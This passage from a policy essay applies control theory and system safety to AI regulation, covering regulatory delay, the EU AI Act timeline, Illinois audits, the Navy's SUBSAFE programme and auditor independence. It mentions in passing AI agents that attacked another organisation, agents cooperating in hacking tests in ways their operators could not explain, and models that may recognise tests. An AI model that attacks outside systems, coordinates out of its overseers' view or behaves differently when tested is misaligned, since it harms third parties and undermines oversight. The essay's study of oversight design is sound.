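Companies may also find it harder to capture several regulators than one. Khan notes that CAISI would develop its measurements together with the firms it measures, and that a body free to update its own standards is continuously open to influence from the most technically capable party. A company that won over CAISI would still face regulators in California and Brussels. But small regulators may be easier to defeat individually. Colorado is a counterexample, because a single state may give way to a lawsuit that the federal government would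 resist.

#### A federal minimum

On 19 November Trahan outlined a different version of the FRONTIER Act that would use "floor preemption", meaning the federal standard would replace weaker state laws but leave stricter ones in force. Obernolte has not signed on, and Trahan may go ahead without him now that Democrats have won both chambers of Congress, according to *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026). On 22 November the National Governors Association suggested that the federal government oversee national and international risks, while states govern how people use AI in areas they already regulate (PYMNTS, *Governors Urge Congress to Preserve State Authority in National AI Framework*).

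A federal minimum suits the current situation better than a freeze, since it leaves state laws in place while the federal system develops. It would avoid gaps, but not every conflict between state and federal law. Suppose federal law required developers to report a short list of incidents within a day, and a state required them to report a much longer list within two weeks. A developer could comply with both, but it might argue in court that the later deadline made the state's law weaker and therefore void. Trahan has not released the full text of the new version, so it is unclear who would decide whether a state law is "more protective".

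## When rules take longer to change than the technology

Any federal or state law on frontier AI has to govern models that improve within months. Leveson observes that standards can take years to develop or change, so they may lag behind current technology and practice. She treats this as one example of the time lags in every control loop, which add up to the control latency.

### What delay does to a control loop

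The following model is an illustration, not a measurement. Suppose that a quantity the regulator watches doubles every T months, and that the regulator's newest information is D months old. The regulator then sees this fraction of the present value:

2^(−D/T)

| Age of the information (D) | Doubling every 7 months | Doubling every 4 months |
|---|---|---|
| 3 months | 74% | 59% |
| 6 months | 55% | 35% |
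| 12 months | 30% | 13% |
| 18 months | 17% | 4% |

The two doubling times are close to the UK AI Security Institute's estimates of 8 and 4.7 months for hacking tasks, which were made three months apart. Only the ratio of the information delay D to the doubling time T matters, so if the doubling time halves, the regulator has to get its information in half the time to stay equally well informed.

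If a regulator takes 24 months to write and apply a rule, using a measurement that was already 6 months old when it started, the measured quantity will have grown substantially by the time the rule applies. The growth will be about 20-fold if the quantity doubles every 7 months, and about 180-fold if it doubles every 4 months.

Delay can also make a controller do too much. Leveson gives the example of steering a ship, which changes course some time after the rudder moves. A helmsman who sees no response turns the rudder further, and the ship swings past its heading. The University of Leeds' *Delay, Overshoot And Oscillation* explains that in models of limited growth, a delay in the limiting loop lets the system overshoot the limit and then oscillate around it. A regulator could do the same by drafting strict rules after an accident, applying them when developers have already fixed the fault,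 and relaxing them just as a new model makes them necessary.

### How long the EU AI Act took

The European Commission proposed the AI Act in April 2021. It covered particular uses of AI, such as screening job applicants, and had no separate rules for the general-purpose models behind chatbots. OpenAI launched ChatGPT in November 2022, and the European Parliament added rules for these models to its version of the bill in June 2023. The Act entered into force in August 2024.

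The table divides the total into four stages, and this division is an interpretation. The later dates come from the European Commission's *Timeline for the Implementation of the EU AI Act*. High-risk systems are those that could seriously affect people's health, safety or rights.

| Stage | Rules for general-purpose models | Duties for high-risk systems |
|---|---|---|
| Notice | November 2022 to June 2023, about 7 months | Before April 2021 |
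| Decide | To August 2024, about 13 months | April 2021 to August 2024, 39 months |
| Implement | To August 2025, when the duties began, 12 months | To December 2027, or August 2028 for AI built into regulated products, 40 or 48 months |
| Enforce | To August 2026, when the Commission's powers began, 12 months | No separate waiting period |
| Total | About 44 months | 79 or 87 months |

The first figure is correct only if ChatGPT was the change that legislators should have noticed. OpenAI had released GPT-3, an earlier general-purpose model, in mid-2020. Counting from that release, legislators took about three years to notice.

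The AI Act's duties on model developers applied for a year before the Commission could investigate, order corrections or impose fines (Soares, 2026, *Brussels Gains New AI Act Enforcement Powers as Autonomous AI Tests Regulators*). A developer that ignored them during that year risked little from the Commission, although a later investigation might be costly.

The high-risk duties took longer because they depended on technical standards, which companies were to use to show that they complied, and on national authorities, both of which were late. In the preamble to *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), EU legislators gave these delays as the main reasons for moving the start of the duties from August 2026 to December 2027. For AI in regulated products such as medical devices, the start moved from August 2027 to August 2028.

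The Commission proposed the postponement on 19 November 2025, according to Digital Policy Alert's *Digital Omnibus on AI Regulation*. The Council, which represents the member states, adopted it on 29 June 2026, and it entered into force on 27 July, six days before the original deadline. Garrigues' *The AI Digital Omnibus Regulation has been published* (2026) describes the publication as "at the very last minute". For eight months companies had to prepare for a date that would probably move. Those that prepared early spent money sooner than they had to and may wait longer next time.

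The sixteen-month postponement also gives companies time to bring more systems under an exemption. If a company has lawfully sold one unit of a high-risk system before the duties start, it can keep selling the same model without meeting them until it significantly changes the design. Software changes so often, though, that many systems will probably lose the exemption.

Ontario's failure to apply new safety rules to existing wells contributed to the *E. coli* contamination at Walkerton in May 2000. By 1992 the province attached standard safety conditions to new approvals, but nobody reviewed the old ones, including the 1979 approval of the town's Well 5. From 1994 its guidelines called for continuous chlorine monitoring at wells exposed to surface water, as Well 5 was, but the province had no programme to apply this to existing wells. Leveson writes that automatic monitoring and shut-off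 valves would have prevented the deaths from the contamination.

The 2026 amendment also bans AI systems that produce sexual images of identifiable people without their consent. This ban will take effect much faster, on 2 December 2026, less than five months after legislators signed the amendment. A ban probably needs less preparation than a duty to meet a technical standard.

### Illinois's audits

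Governor JB Pritzker signed Illinois's SB 315 on 6 July 2026. The law takes effect in January 2027, but its requirement for an annual independent third-party audit starts a year later, according to Skadden's *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* (2026). A developer that first qualifies after that has 90 days to comply, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026). Greenberg Traurig's *Illinois Enacts Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* (2026) reports that many of the law's other substantive duties also begin in 2028.

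Illinois decided quickly. Its House passed the bill by 110 votes to 0 on 27 May, and the governor signed it 40 days later. Legislators had similar laws from California and New York to build on. Most of the delay is therefore in implementation, with 18 months between signature and the first audits. In that time, a quantity that doubles every 7 months grows about 6-fold, and one that doubles every 4 months grows about 23-fold.

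The Computer & Communications Industry Association, the trade group that favours a single national standard, argues that no credible system of independent AI auditors exists yet (Tech Jacks Solutions, 2026), which is a practical reason for the wait. Its members would prefer fewer such duties, but inexperienced auditors could give regulators false reassurance. An audit requirement also goes out of date more slowly than a list of required safeguards, because auditors in 2028 can examine whatever models and safety measures exist by then.

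The 6-fold and 23-fold figures describe something that grows exponentially, such as the length of task an AI agent can complete. The risk of a serious accident may grow at a different rate, because it also depends on how companies use the agents, what safeguards they apply and whether other obstacles remain, such as the skill needed in a laboratory. If the danger rose by the same amount each month for five years, information six months old at the end of that period would still capture 90 per cent of the danger. Danger could also stay low for a long time and then jump when a model crosses some threshold, in which case even a short delay could matter a lot.

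### A simulation of pausing AI

A team at the 2026 AI Safety Camp, a research programme for people working on AI risk, built a system dynamics model of how governments might come to pause or limit AI development. Like the Vioxx and NASA models, it consists of loops that reinforce or counteract each other.

The technology and the market form the bottom level of the model, where each advance in AI helps to produce the next. These advances lead to present harms and to fear of future ones, and both add to public grievance. Grievance leads to regulation, which activists speed up and industry lobbying obstructs, and regulation slows the advances. Most quantities in the model run from 0 to 1. For AI capability, 1 means artificial general intelligence, and the team that built the model warns that many of its assumptions fail at that point. The model also assumes that incidents occur at a steady rate,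 although real ones are sudden and unpredictable.

The team found that many steps separate an advance in AI from a regulation, and that each step weakens the signal and adds delay. It concluded that laws requiring only transparency may matter more than they seem to if they help governments respond faster to later incidents.

People can use the model to see what their own assumptions imply and where two people who disagree about a pause differ, but it cannot predict when a pause will happen. The team reconsidered the model's logic when a result looked implausible, so plausible results are not independent evidence that the model is right. The team had also not yet varied the settings systematically to see which results hold, as the MIT group did for NASA's Technical Authority.

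A smaller model by the same team contains only a growing capacity, C, and a limiter, L, which responds to the gap between them. These equations behave as the team describes:

dC/dt = a(C − L)

dL/dt = k(C − L)

Here a is the rate at which the gap feeds growth, and k is the rate at which it strengthens the limit. Subtracting one equation from the other shows that the gap grows or shrinks at the rate a − k. Capacity grows exponentially if k is smaller than a, grows linearly if they are equal, and levels off if k is larger.

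In these equations the limiter responds at once. An extension that is not the team's illustrates the effect of delay by making the limiter respond to the gap as it was D months earlier. Let T be the time the gap would take to double if nothing restrained it. By a standard result for equations of this type, no value of k can bring the gap under control if D is more than about 1.44 times T.

With a delay of 6 months and a doubling time of 7 months, the response works if its strength, k, is between 1 and about 2 times the growth rate, a. A weaker response lets the gap grow, and a stronger one causes swings that get larger each time. With a doubling time of 4 months, the longest workable delay is about 5.8 months, so no response strength works with a 6-month delay.

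Real regulation is not this simple, and nobody can measure a or k for AI. The result also assumes a controller that reacts only to old information and never looks ahead.

### Ways to shorten the delay or allow for it

Legislators can write a rule that applies automatically when a model crosses a set threshold. The AI Act presumes that a model poses systemic risk if its training used more than 10^25 computing operations, and the Commission can change this figure without a new law. Such a rule removes most of the time spent deciding, provided that someone can measure whether a model has crossed the threshold. Computing operations are fairly easy to count but are only a rough guide to what a model can do. Capability is closer to what matters, but it can be hard to measure, as the three estimates for GPT-5.6 Sol show.

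Another method is to put stable duties in the statute and the details in a code that officials can revise more easily. The EU's Code of Practice for general-purpose models came out in July 2025, more than two months after the deadline in the Act but three weeks before the duties began. A similar delay in a technical standard helped to stall the high-risk duties. The difference may be that developers can meet the duties on models without following a code. Codes also have less force. In the preamble to the 2026 amendment, legislators noted that they have "limited legal effect", so following one does not create a legal presumption that a company complies.

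Leveson describes giving responsibility to lower levels, which get information sooner, as a common response to delay. For AI, the lowest human level is the developer's staff, and OpenAI's 30-minute limit for clearing alerts is shorter than any regulator could meet. But delegation gives the most discretion to companies under competitive pressure, which have already loosened some of their commitments.

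Standing powers, such as the Commission's over general-purpose models, remove the need to pass a law after a danger appears, but they do little to shorten the delay without staff who can recognise a problem and have time to act on it. Lawfare's *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?* cites a report by the policy organisation Pour Demain that found the AI Office's planned staff and budget inadequate and recommended at least 160 people to supervise general-purpose models by 2030.

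Finally, regulators can act on forecasts. Leveson notes that some delays require a controller to predict when it will need to act. The former AI Security Institute risk modeller's essay on Leveson's book calls slow oversight of fast-changing technology a "regulatory lag dilemma" and suggests that AI forecasting tools could help governments decide faster.

Even a poor forecast can improve on old data. Suppose a regulator's data is 6 months old and the quantity it measures doubles every 4.7 months, but the regulator believes it doubles every 8. The old figure is 41 per cent of the present value, and the mistaken forecast raises the estimate to 69 per cent. The error grows over longer periods. If the regulator uses the same forecast to set a rule that takes effect 30 months after the measurement, it will expect 13-fold growth when the actual growth is about 84-fold. Forecasts are therefore safer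 for deciding when to inspect a model than for setting a number in a statute.

### The case for slow rules

Slow lawmaking gives the people who will live under a rule time to point out its mistakes. The EU learned partly through consultation that the high-risk duties would cost companies more than it had expected. Moving slowly also helped the EU regulate general-purpose models. If it had passed the April 2021 proposal within a year, the Act would have contained no separate rules for them, and legislators would have had to amend it after ChatGPT was released.

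When companies design a product and hire people to check it, they also need to know which rules will apply. A rule that changes every few months can cost more than a strict one that stays the same, and small firms are less able to absorb this cost.

Fast action can also go wrong. The US Commerce Department lifted its order against Anthropic's models after 18 days, and there is no public evidence that the order prevented any harm. Colorado replaced its 2024 AI law within two years, and companies may already have spent money complying with the original.

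The small model with a delay also supports some caution, because responding strongly to old information produced larger swings than responding moderately. It supports moderation only while the delay is short enough for control to be possible. Collecting information slowly has no such benefit. Consultation mostly happens while legislators decide, so a regulator could learn about new AI models faster, and have its staff ready on the day a law takes effect, without reducing consultation.

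## Proposals for redesigning AI oversight from system safety

A company's own staff can react to a danger faster than any regulator, but they work under the company's cost and schedule pressures. The US Navy has addressed this problem since 1963 through its submarine safety programme, SUBSAFE, which Leveson says illustrates most of the principles in her book. Several researchers have proposed changes to AI oversight that draw on system safety, and AI companies have made promises that resemble parts of it.

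### How SUBSAFE works

On 10 April 1963 the nuclear submarine USS *Thresher* sank during a deep test dive, killing all 129 people aboard. A court of inquiry concluded that a joint in a seawater pipe had failed. Spray short-circuited electrical equipment, the reactor shut down, and ice in the air system stopped the crew from emptying the ballast tanks to surface. During the submarine's last shipyard stay, inspectors had tested 145 of its roughly 3,000 such joints, on condition that the tests did not delay the ship. They found 14 per cent substandard, which suggests more than 400 bad joints in all, but the Navy let the submarine sail.

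SUBSAFE began 54 days after the loss. It enforces only two safety constraints: the hull must stay watertight, and the crew must be able to recover from flooding. Other programmes handle fire, weapons and the reactor. In Leveson's view, this narrow scope makes the extra rigour more acceptable and practical.

The Navy divides responsibility among three authorities. Programme managers are responsible for cost, schedule and quality, but they can choose only from designs that an Independent Technical Authority has approved. A separate safety and quality office enforces the requirements and can challenge the other two. Managers must meet these requirements even when they complain that doing so will delay a submarine. By contrast, the FDA's safety office and OpenAI's Safety Advisory Group can only advise.

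To certify a submarine, the Navy demands "objective quality evidence", meaning statements of fact that someone can verify by observation, measurement or test. Even a perfect weld does not count without it. The Navy does not use probabilistic risk estimates as evidence because they are usually impossible to verify. Certification also has to last for the submarine's whole life, so anyone who later works on a critical part must document that they have restored it.

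Shipyards audit themselves, local Navy officials audit the shipyards, and headquarters audits both. In his talk *The US Navy's Submarine Safety Standards*, Schaffer (2015), then deputy director of the Navy's submarine safety office, explained that the Navy publishes a yearly list of firms authorised to work on submarines. It audits each firm every two years and keeps it on the list only if the results are satisfactory. A headquarters audit team has 20 to 30 members, about 80 per cent of whom come from other sites in the programme and take what they learn back to their own workplaces.

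Until 1986 the Navy audited only individual ships. It then decided that people had become complacent and were assuming a second audit would find nothing. Since then it has audited every level of the control structure, including its own headquarters.

### The record, and two failures of evidence

Between 1915 and 1963, the Navy lost a submarine outside combat about once every three years (15 by Leveson's count, 16 according to the U.S. Naval Institute). It has never lost one with SUBSAFE certification. At the old rate it would have lost nearly 20 more by 2023, but WHRO (2023), a public broadcaster, reported only one loss since *Thresher*. Submarine technology also changed greatly over those decades, so SUBSAFE probably does not explain the whole difference. A 2005 accident provides more direct evidence. The USS *San Francisco* hit an underwater mountain at speed and one sailor died, but the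 hull did not flood and the submarine returned to port under its own power.

The one later loss, the USS *Scorpion* in 1968, is weak evidence for or against SUBSAFE. The Navy had put off its SUBSAFE inspections to return it to service sooner, and Leveson writes that the submarine was not certified. She also reports that the most likely cause was one of its own torpedoes exploding, a danger SUBSAFE does not cover.

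Schaffer described two cases in which the evidence was bad. In the first, the Navy's side asked both a metal distributor, Bristol Alloys, and the original mill for the records of one part, and the two sets did not match. Investigators found widespread falsification, and the distributor's owner went to jail. In the second, a civilian standard for pipes had made optional some tests that the Navy still required. Suppliers stopped doing the tests, and the Navy's own inspectors also misread the change, so pipe without the full tests went into submarines. The second check exposed the fraud because it used an independent source, but it did not help with the pipes because the inspectors shared the suppliers' mistaken belief.

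### What an AI company lacks

About 40,000 people work under SUBSAFE, many of them private contractors, so profit-making firms can meet such requirements. Leveson thinks most of the programme could move to commercial industry, and that the main difference is an organisation's basic goals. The table's comparison of the two settings is an interpretation, not part of her analysis.

| | Navy submarines | Frontier AI models |
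|---|---|---|
| Safety constraints | Two physical ones, stable for decades | Many possible harms, which change as models improve |
| Time to build | About five years | Often months between models |
| Evidence | Tests against a written specification | Tests of behaviour, which a model may recognise as tests |
| Who can refuse | Authorities independent of the programme manager | Mostly executives, though a committee of the OpenAI Foundation can halt a release |
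| If the answer is no | The contractor has no other navy to sell to | A rival may release a similar model first |

NASA has already tried to learn from the Navy. A joint team began comparing their safety practices in August 2002, according to NASA's *NNBE Interim Report* (2002), six months before the loss of *Columbia*. NASA later planned a technical authority with the same name as the Navy's, but seems to have moved the function into its regular engineering organisation within a few years. If one government engineering agency struggled to adopt part of another's system, a company with competitors will probably find it harder.

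The narrow scope may be the easiest feature to copy. A developer could choose one constraint it can test, such as that no agent in training reaches the internet without permission, and apply separate authority, verifiable evidence and repeated audits only to that constraint.

### Widening the system that regulators examine

Roel Dobbe, who studies AI in public institutions at Delft University of Technology, thinks AI policy began by focusing on the wrong thing. *AI Safety is Stuck in Technical Terms* (Dobbe, 2025) responds to the first *International AI Safety Report*, written by 96 experts. That report defined a system as AI models combined with components such as user interfaces and filters, which leaves out the people who use it and the procedures they follow. It defined safety largely as avoiding harmful outputs.

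In Dobbe's view, this confuses a model's reliability with safety. A facial recognition system can be very accurate and still help a government persecute a minority. An AI weather forecast can be wrong without endangering an aircraft, because pilots get newer measurements and train for sudden changes. The control flaw he addresses is a system boundary drawn too tightly, which hides possible controls such as training requirements or a ban on certain uses. He also argues that once developers know how a model malfunctions, they can foresee the harm and should not leave users to prevent it.

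The EU's Code of Practice for general-purpose models was still a draft when Dobbe wrote. The drafters had assigned technical and non-technical measures to separate working groups, and he objected that safety depends on how the two interact. He shared the concern that the technology industry dominated the bodies writing product safety standards for the AI Act. He argued that such standards would never be sufficient even without that influence, because they concentrate on technical measures, and he saw the Code as a place for broader requirements. He offered system safety as a blueprint but drafted no clauses. The final Code contains organisational duties, such as deadlines for incident reports, though the drafters may well have included them without his advice.

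He concludes that "safe general-purpose AI" is an oxymoron and that simpler models would often suit safety-critical work better. This advice is useful to a hospital choosing software, but less so to a developer testing its own agents, where no outside user has chosen anything. His point about boundaries fits the Hugging Face attack, which depended on disabled safeguards and misread alerts as well as on the models. The case for his approach rests on analogy with aviation and other industries, since nobody has compared a regulator that uses it with one that does not.

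### Public figures and confidential data

Regulators who accept this wider boundary need to know how a company actually works, and public documents often leave out who is responsible for what. Carlucci and colleagues separate two kinds of information. A developer can show that a control exists, and who operates it, with a sufficiently detailed description. To show that the control still works, the developer has to measure it repeatedly. They suggest measuring:

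- how much agent activity the monitors cover, and how long it takes to act on an alert;
- how many code changes agents submit compared with what reviewers can handle, and how good a sample of the reviews is;
- how many exceptions to access rules are in force, and how old they are.

These figures address drift and control latency, which a single assessment can easily miss. Suppose reviewers can check 200 changes a week, and agents submit 150 a week in January and 600 in June. The share of changes that people can check properly would fall from all of them to a third, even if the safety framework stayed the same.

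Publishing all the operating data would help attackers, since a list of exceptions shows them where to get in. Carlucci and colleagues therefore propose two tiers of disclosure. The public would get aggregate or redacted indicators in the company's safety reports, and a designated auditor, which could be a national AI safety institute or a contractor, would see the full data in confidence. Someone with this data could also rank the hazards by likelihood and severity, which the researchers declined to do from public sources.

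The proposal improves feedback but gives the auditor no control action, so a bad finding still has an effect only if a board or regulator acts on it. Nobody has yet tried the full scheme at a frontier developer. METR's October assessment of Anthropic was similar in form, with public conclusions and redacted evidence, but it measured the speed of research rather than the condition of the company's controls.

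### Six lessons from older disasters

A company can also receive good information and disregard it. In *Unsafe at any AUC*, Kroll, Smart and colleagues (2026) describe six lessons that organisations keep failing to learn. AUC is a common score for a model's accuracy, and the title adapts Ralph Nader's *Unsafe at Any Speed*, a 1965 book on car safety. The table gives one of their cases for each lesson. The control flaws named in the last column are an interpretation.

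| Lesson | Earlier case | In AI | Control flaw |
|---|---|---|---|
| Organisations underestimate risk | Knowledge of the plant's maintenance was scattered at Three Mile Island | Companies treat benchmark scores as safety | Wrong process model |
| Incentives override safety | Boeing suppressed safety work on the 737 MAX | Safety reviewers cannot veto a launch | Missing control action |
| Constant rush uses up safety margins | Soviet leaders hurried the building of nuclear plants before Chernobyl | Firms see themselves in a race | Checks skipped or too late |
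| Nobody wants bad news | Silicon Valley Bank changed its model's assumptions after a worrying stress test | Companies sideline research on harms | Suppressed feedback |
| Safe parts can make an unsafe system | Chernobyl's operators said they had followed procedure | Developers rely on filters around a model | No control over interactions |
| Blame moves downwards | Prosecutors charged the safety driver of an Uber test car that killed a pedestrian | A "human in the loop" answers for the model's errors | Responsibility without enough authority or information |

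Kroll and colleagues recommend appointing people to challenge safety claims, keeping records that link a system's behaviour to earlier decisions, and protecting staff who raise concerns. They warn that each practice can become a ritual. Experiments have found that an appointed devil's advocate has limited effect when colleagues see the role as an exercise. Managers also cannot simply install a safety culture, which is a reason to doubt that copying SUBSAFE's organisation chart would reproduce its safety record.

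Their most developed example comes from the technology industry. Teams that run large websites agree with management in advance on an error budget, the amount of failure they will accept. A service that promises to be available 99.9 per cent of the time may fail for about 43 minutes in a month. Once the service has used up its budget, the team delays new features. Managers can often override this, but the process is deliberately difficult and requires a review afterwards. The agreement matters because people accept a delay more readily when they settled the conditions before anyone had a launch date to protect.

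This method has a long record with websites, but using it for AI safety would rest on an analogy. Kroll and colleagues acknowledge that it tolerates some failure, whereas safety engineers try to prevent defined losses altogether. It works because downtime costs the company money. When the harm falls on outsiders, Kroll and colleagues think the commitment has to come from regulation or other external pressure. They reject the debate about AI as an existential threat, but their lessons do not depend on that position, and Carlucci and colleagues used related methods to study loss of control.

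### Who helps to draw the map

Experts wrote all these proposals, but De Troya and colleagues tested a different approach in their study of the Dutch city's welfare software, published in August 2026. The six participants from the city, the ombudsman's office and civil society organisations annotated the draft map, while two more city employees only gave interviews. The researchers then used the combined map for an STPA that follows an imaginary welfare applicant through four loss scenarios.

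In the first, the software uses out-of-date personal data, and a caseworker accepts its wrong answer because the program seems simply to apply the law. The applicant complains, but the city handles the complaint as a single case, so nobody notices a pattern or asks the contractor for a correction. The ombudsman then asks how the software was tested and learns only that there were "legal tests". Finally, a civil society organisation considers going to court but has no error figures to use as evidence. Each of them could help to correct the mistake, but lacks the feedback to do so.

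The researchers found no evidence that the real software had violated anyone's rights. They warn that a public register listing risk assessments without their results can falsely reassure people. They suggest designing registers more for ombudsmen, journalists and researchers, who can question what they read. AI companies' public safety reports could mislead in the same way if they only confirm that a test took place.

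This is the only one of the four academic proposals that researchers tried out with people involved in overseeing a working system. The trial was small, and no welfare applicants or software developers took part. The ombudsman's staff doubted that system maps suited their work, which concerns how a decision affects a person. The software applies fixed legal rules and is far simpler than a frontier model. The city also cooperated voluntarily.

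### What companies and lawmakers have taken up

In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Amodei proposed embedding outside evaluators in AI companies as the first of three steps, followed by coordination within the industry and between governments. Anthropic committed to the first step alone, and Altman promised that OpenAI would match it, according to ANI's *Sam Altman, Elon Musk endorse Dario Amodei's suggestion to slow pace of AI development...* (September 2026). Embedding evaluators addresses the control flaws of filtered feedback and slow escalation.

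METR's 11 weeks of work with Anthropic are the closest published example of such access, but Anthropic had invited METR before making the pledge, and METR was answering a specific question. OpenAI also gave METR and Redwood Research access after the Hugging Face attack. Both cases show that outsiders can work with a developer's internal evidence and publish conclusions. Neither case tested whether an evaluator who is always present would notice a danger before an accident, or could make anyone act on it.

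OpenAI has also called for safety cases before frontier training runs continue. A safety case is a structured argument that an activity is safe enough, with evidence for each claim and, ideally, someone assigned to challenge it. Under this rule, work would stop until somebody had shown that it could safely continue, whereas now it tends to continue until somebody finds a reason to stop. In July, OpenAI's responders restarted the hacking tests before they understood how the agents were cooperating. If the company had required a safety case for that restart, the responders would have had to admit that they could not yet explain the cooperation.

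Like a safety case, SUBSAFE certification puts the burden of proof on those seeking approval, but it accepts only verifiable facts. A safety case for a training run would have to include predictions about a model that does not fully exist yet. Its strongest evidence would concern the training environment, such as a test showing that the training computers cannot reach outside networks. If the company's own executives judge the case, they could still accept a weak one.

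Lawmakers in California have proposed registering AI auditors. This addresses a different flaw, which is that nobody checks the competence or conduct of the people who supply the feedback. Illinois will need AI auditors when its requirement begins in 2028. The Navy's list of authorised firms suggests that a register is useful mainly if the authority keeps re-examining the firms on it. Registration alone would not decide who chooses and pays the auditor.

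### Auditors who depend on the company

An evaluator that a developer pays or invites into its offices has reasons to be lenient, since it may want another contract or fear losing access. Drug companies' user fees raised a similar concern about the FDA. METR was not paid, but it still needed OpenAI's approval to publish its findings on GPT-5.6 Sol. Kroll and colleagues also describe the risk of symbolic compliance, in which firms adopt the outward forms of safety without changing their practices.

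Experience with SUBSAFE suggests that auditors can work closely with a site without ruining the audit. The auditors are colleagues from similar sites, and the site under audit helps make their report accurate. But headquarters can withdraw the site's authorisation, and the site cannot replace the auditors with friendlier ones. The complacency of 1986 shows that audits can also weaken when no developer is paying for a good result.

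A government could apply the same principle to AI by charging all frontier developers a fee and assigning the auditors itself. A developer could then no longer reward a lenient auditor with more work. The regulator would still depend on the industry for money, but no single company could withhold it. Auditors would also need a legal right to see the evidence and to report a serious danger to the regulator without the developer's approval.

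The Bristol Alloys case adds a check that does not depend on goodwill. Auditors can compare a developer's records with those of a party with no reason to alter them, such as a cloud provider or an organisation whose systems the agents contacted. OpenAI and Hugging Face identified the July attackers by matching evidence in this way. Until auditors have the right to make such comparisons and independent records to use, an embedded evaluator may still help the developer's staff find problems, but a regulator should not treat the lack of a public warning from the evaluator as evidence that the company is safe.

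## What control models of institutions leave out

Stronger auditors and narrower safety constraints can repair a weak control structure, but some institutional problems do not come from weak control. People disagree about what a regulator should achieve, companies influence the agencies that supervise them, and official procedures differ from what staff do. Sociologists and rival schools of safety research give reasons to doubt that STAMP can model all of this.

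How much each doubt matters depends on how the model is used. Carlucci and colleagues mostly used theirs as a checklist, to look for duties that nobody was responsible for and decisions made without feedback. Spencer used hers to explain why Bear Stearns collapsed. The MIT group ran its NASA model as a simulation. A checklist is useful if it finds something worth fixing. An explanation has to be right about the causes, and a simulation also has to be right about how strong each cause is.

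### Goals that people dispute

A controller needs a goal, and STPA begins with a list of losses to prevent. Much of the politics of AI is a dispute over what belongs on that list. One legislator may fear a catastrophe and want slower development, while another thinks that delay would deprive patients of new medicines. They could agree on every fact about a model and still want the regulator to do opposite things.

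Leveson's group concedes that engineers cannot settle questions that involve moral and political judgement. *Beyond Normal Accidents and High Reliability Organizations* (Dulac, Marais and Leveson, 2011) calls these questions "trans-scientific", a term borrowed from Alvin Weinberg, a former head of Oak Ridge National Laboratory. In a shorter version of the argument, Leveson and colleagues write that managers need ways to reach consensus among groups, some of which have little power, but they do not supply any.

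Analysts can best answer this objection by starting with losses that nearly everyone wants to prevent. The Navy has little reason to trade away SUBSAFE's requirements, because a flooded submarine is also a disaster for its mission. Hardly anyone wants an AI agent to break into a hospital's network. Analysts can also list losses on both sides, as the Vioxx team did. The objection therefore barely affects a narrow checklist, but it is serious for anyone designing a regulator for AI as a whole, because whoever wrote the list of losses would settle much of the political question before the analysis began.

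### Governance written as equations

Basir (2025), in *The Social Responsibility Stack*, takes the control idea further than Leveson does. Basir, an engineer at the University of Waterloo in Canada, proposes turning social values into numerical limits on AI systems, with a governance board as the top controller. His framework has six layers, from defining the values to governing the whole system, and he writes it as a control problem:

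x(t+1) = f(x(t), u(t), w(t))

y(t) = h(x(t)) + v(t)

u(t) = π(y(0), …, y(t); κ)

Here x is the state of the AI system together with the people and organisation using it. The intervention is u, such as more human review or a return to an earlier version, and w is any outside disturbance, such as a change in the patients a hospital treats. The measurements are y, and v is the error in them. The rule π determines the intervention, using the limits and permitted actions, κ, that the board has set. The aim is to keep four measured quantities within their limits.

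One of Basir's examples is software that helps an emergency department decide which patients to treat first. The table gives his quantities and illustrative limits, with an interpretation in the last column.

| Quantity | Calculation | Limit | What a hospital would have to supply |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fairness drift | Distance between the system's predictions for a group of patients now and at the start | At most 0.05 | Enough comparable patients in each group |
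| Autonomy | One minus the share of decisions made without meaningful human review | At least 0.80 | A definition of "meaningful" |
| Cognitive burden | Weighted sum of time spent switching, time spent on explanations and a workload score | No higher than the baseline | The weights, and staff with time to answer a questionnaire |
| Explanation clarity | Users' average comprehension score | At least 4 out of 5 | A comprehension test |

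The fairness measure compares the system with its own past. A system that was unfair at the start and never changes scores a perfect zero, and correcting the unfairness makes its score worse. Basir also sets a separate limit on how much the rate of missed cases may differ between groups, so a hospital would need both.

He gives two formulas for autonomy, which can lead to different conclusions. Suppose the software makes 1,000 decisions in a week and nurses properly review 850 of them. By the formula in the table, autonomy is 0.85, which is acceptable. The other formula counts the actions that the software forces on users or does not let them reverse. If the nurses took 1,000 actions that week and could not refuse or undo 250 of them, autonomy is 0.75, and the hospital has to intervene.

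These problems are fixable, but nobody has specified f or h, the functions that describe how a hospital responds to an intervention and how its state shows up in the measurements. Engineers can prove that a thermostat will hold a room's temperature because they know how fast the room warms. Basir calls his equations illustrative and claims no such guarantee. Manheim and Homewood (2025), in *Limits of Safe AI Deployment*, note that control theory requires a known system and sufficient feedback. They would reserve the word "control" for operational action before or during a system's use, and call the work of a governance board oversight. STAMP uses "control" much more broadly, which does little harm in a diagram but can mislead next to equations, because readers may expect the certainty that equations give in engineering.

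A frontier developer that tracked only Basir's four quantities would also miss an agent that attacks another company. To detect this, it would need to count unauthorised network connections and track the alert times and monitoring coverage that Carlucci and colleagues suggest. It could measure all of these more reliably than autonomy, and probably more reliably than a model's capability.

The framework's main benefit is that somebody has to write down each limit and take responsibility for it. Basir has not yet built or tested a version, and he warns that it could decline into "symbolic compliance" without trained auditors and clear escalation routes.

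### Companies that act on their regulators

In Leveson's diagram of a regulated industry, lobbying is one of the ways Congress learns how well its laws are working. Lobbyists supply this information in order to change the law, so the same channel carries both feedback to the controller and pressure on it.

Test evidence can work in the same way. Kroll and colleagues recount that when Boeing added a new subsystem to the 737 MAX, it argued to regulators that the subsystem's good performance on a military tanker was sufficient evidence. The MAX version differed in important ways that pilots did not know about, and fatal accidents followed. On a control diagram, the process would have appeared to be working, because the company sent evidence and the regulator assessed it.

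Some STAMP models do include interests. The Vioxx models included the industry fees that might make FDA staff hesitate to recall a drug. In *Archetypes for Organisational Safety*, Marais and Leveson use system dynamics to describe common patterns of behaviour that lead organisations to accidents. But these models treat an interest as a steady pressure on people who would otherwise choose safety, while companies also plan which evidence to show, which office to approach and when to threaten a lawsuit.

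Analysts in this tradition usually assume good faith. Dulac and colleagues stress that nobody responsible for the contaminated water at Walkerton wanted children to die. The assumption is sensible, since people who expect blame tell investigators less, but it can lead to the wrong remedy. An analyst who finds that a regulator received misleading reports will probably recommend a better reporting channel, which helps little if the company meant to mislead.

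This objection is most serious for explanations, because an account that leaves out strategy can get the causes wrong. A checklist is easier to fix, because the analyst can record, for each report a controller relies on, who wrote it and what that person would lose if the news were bad.

### Structures for show

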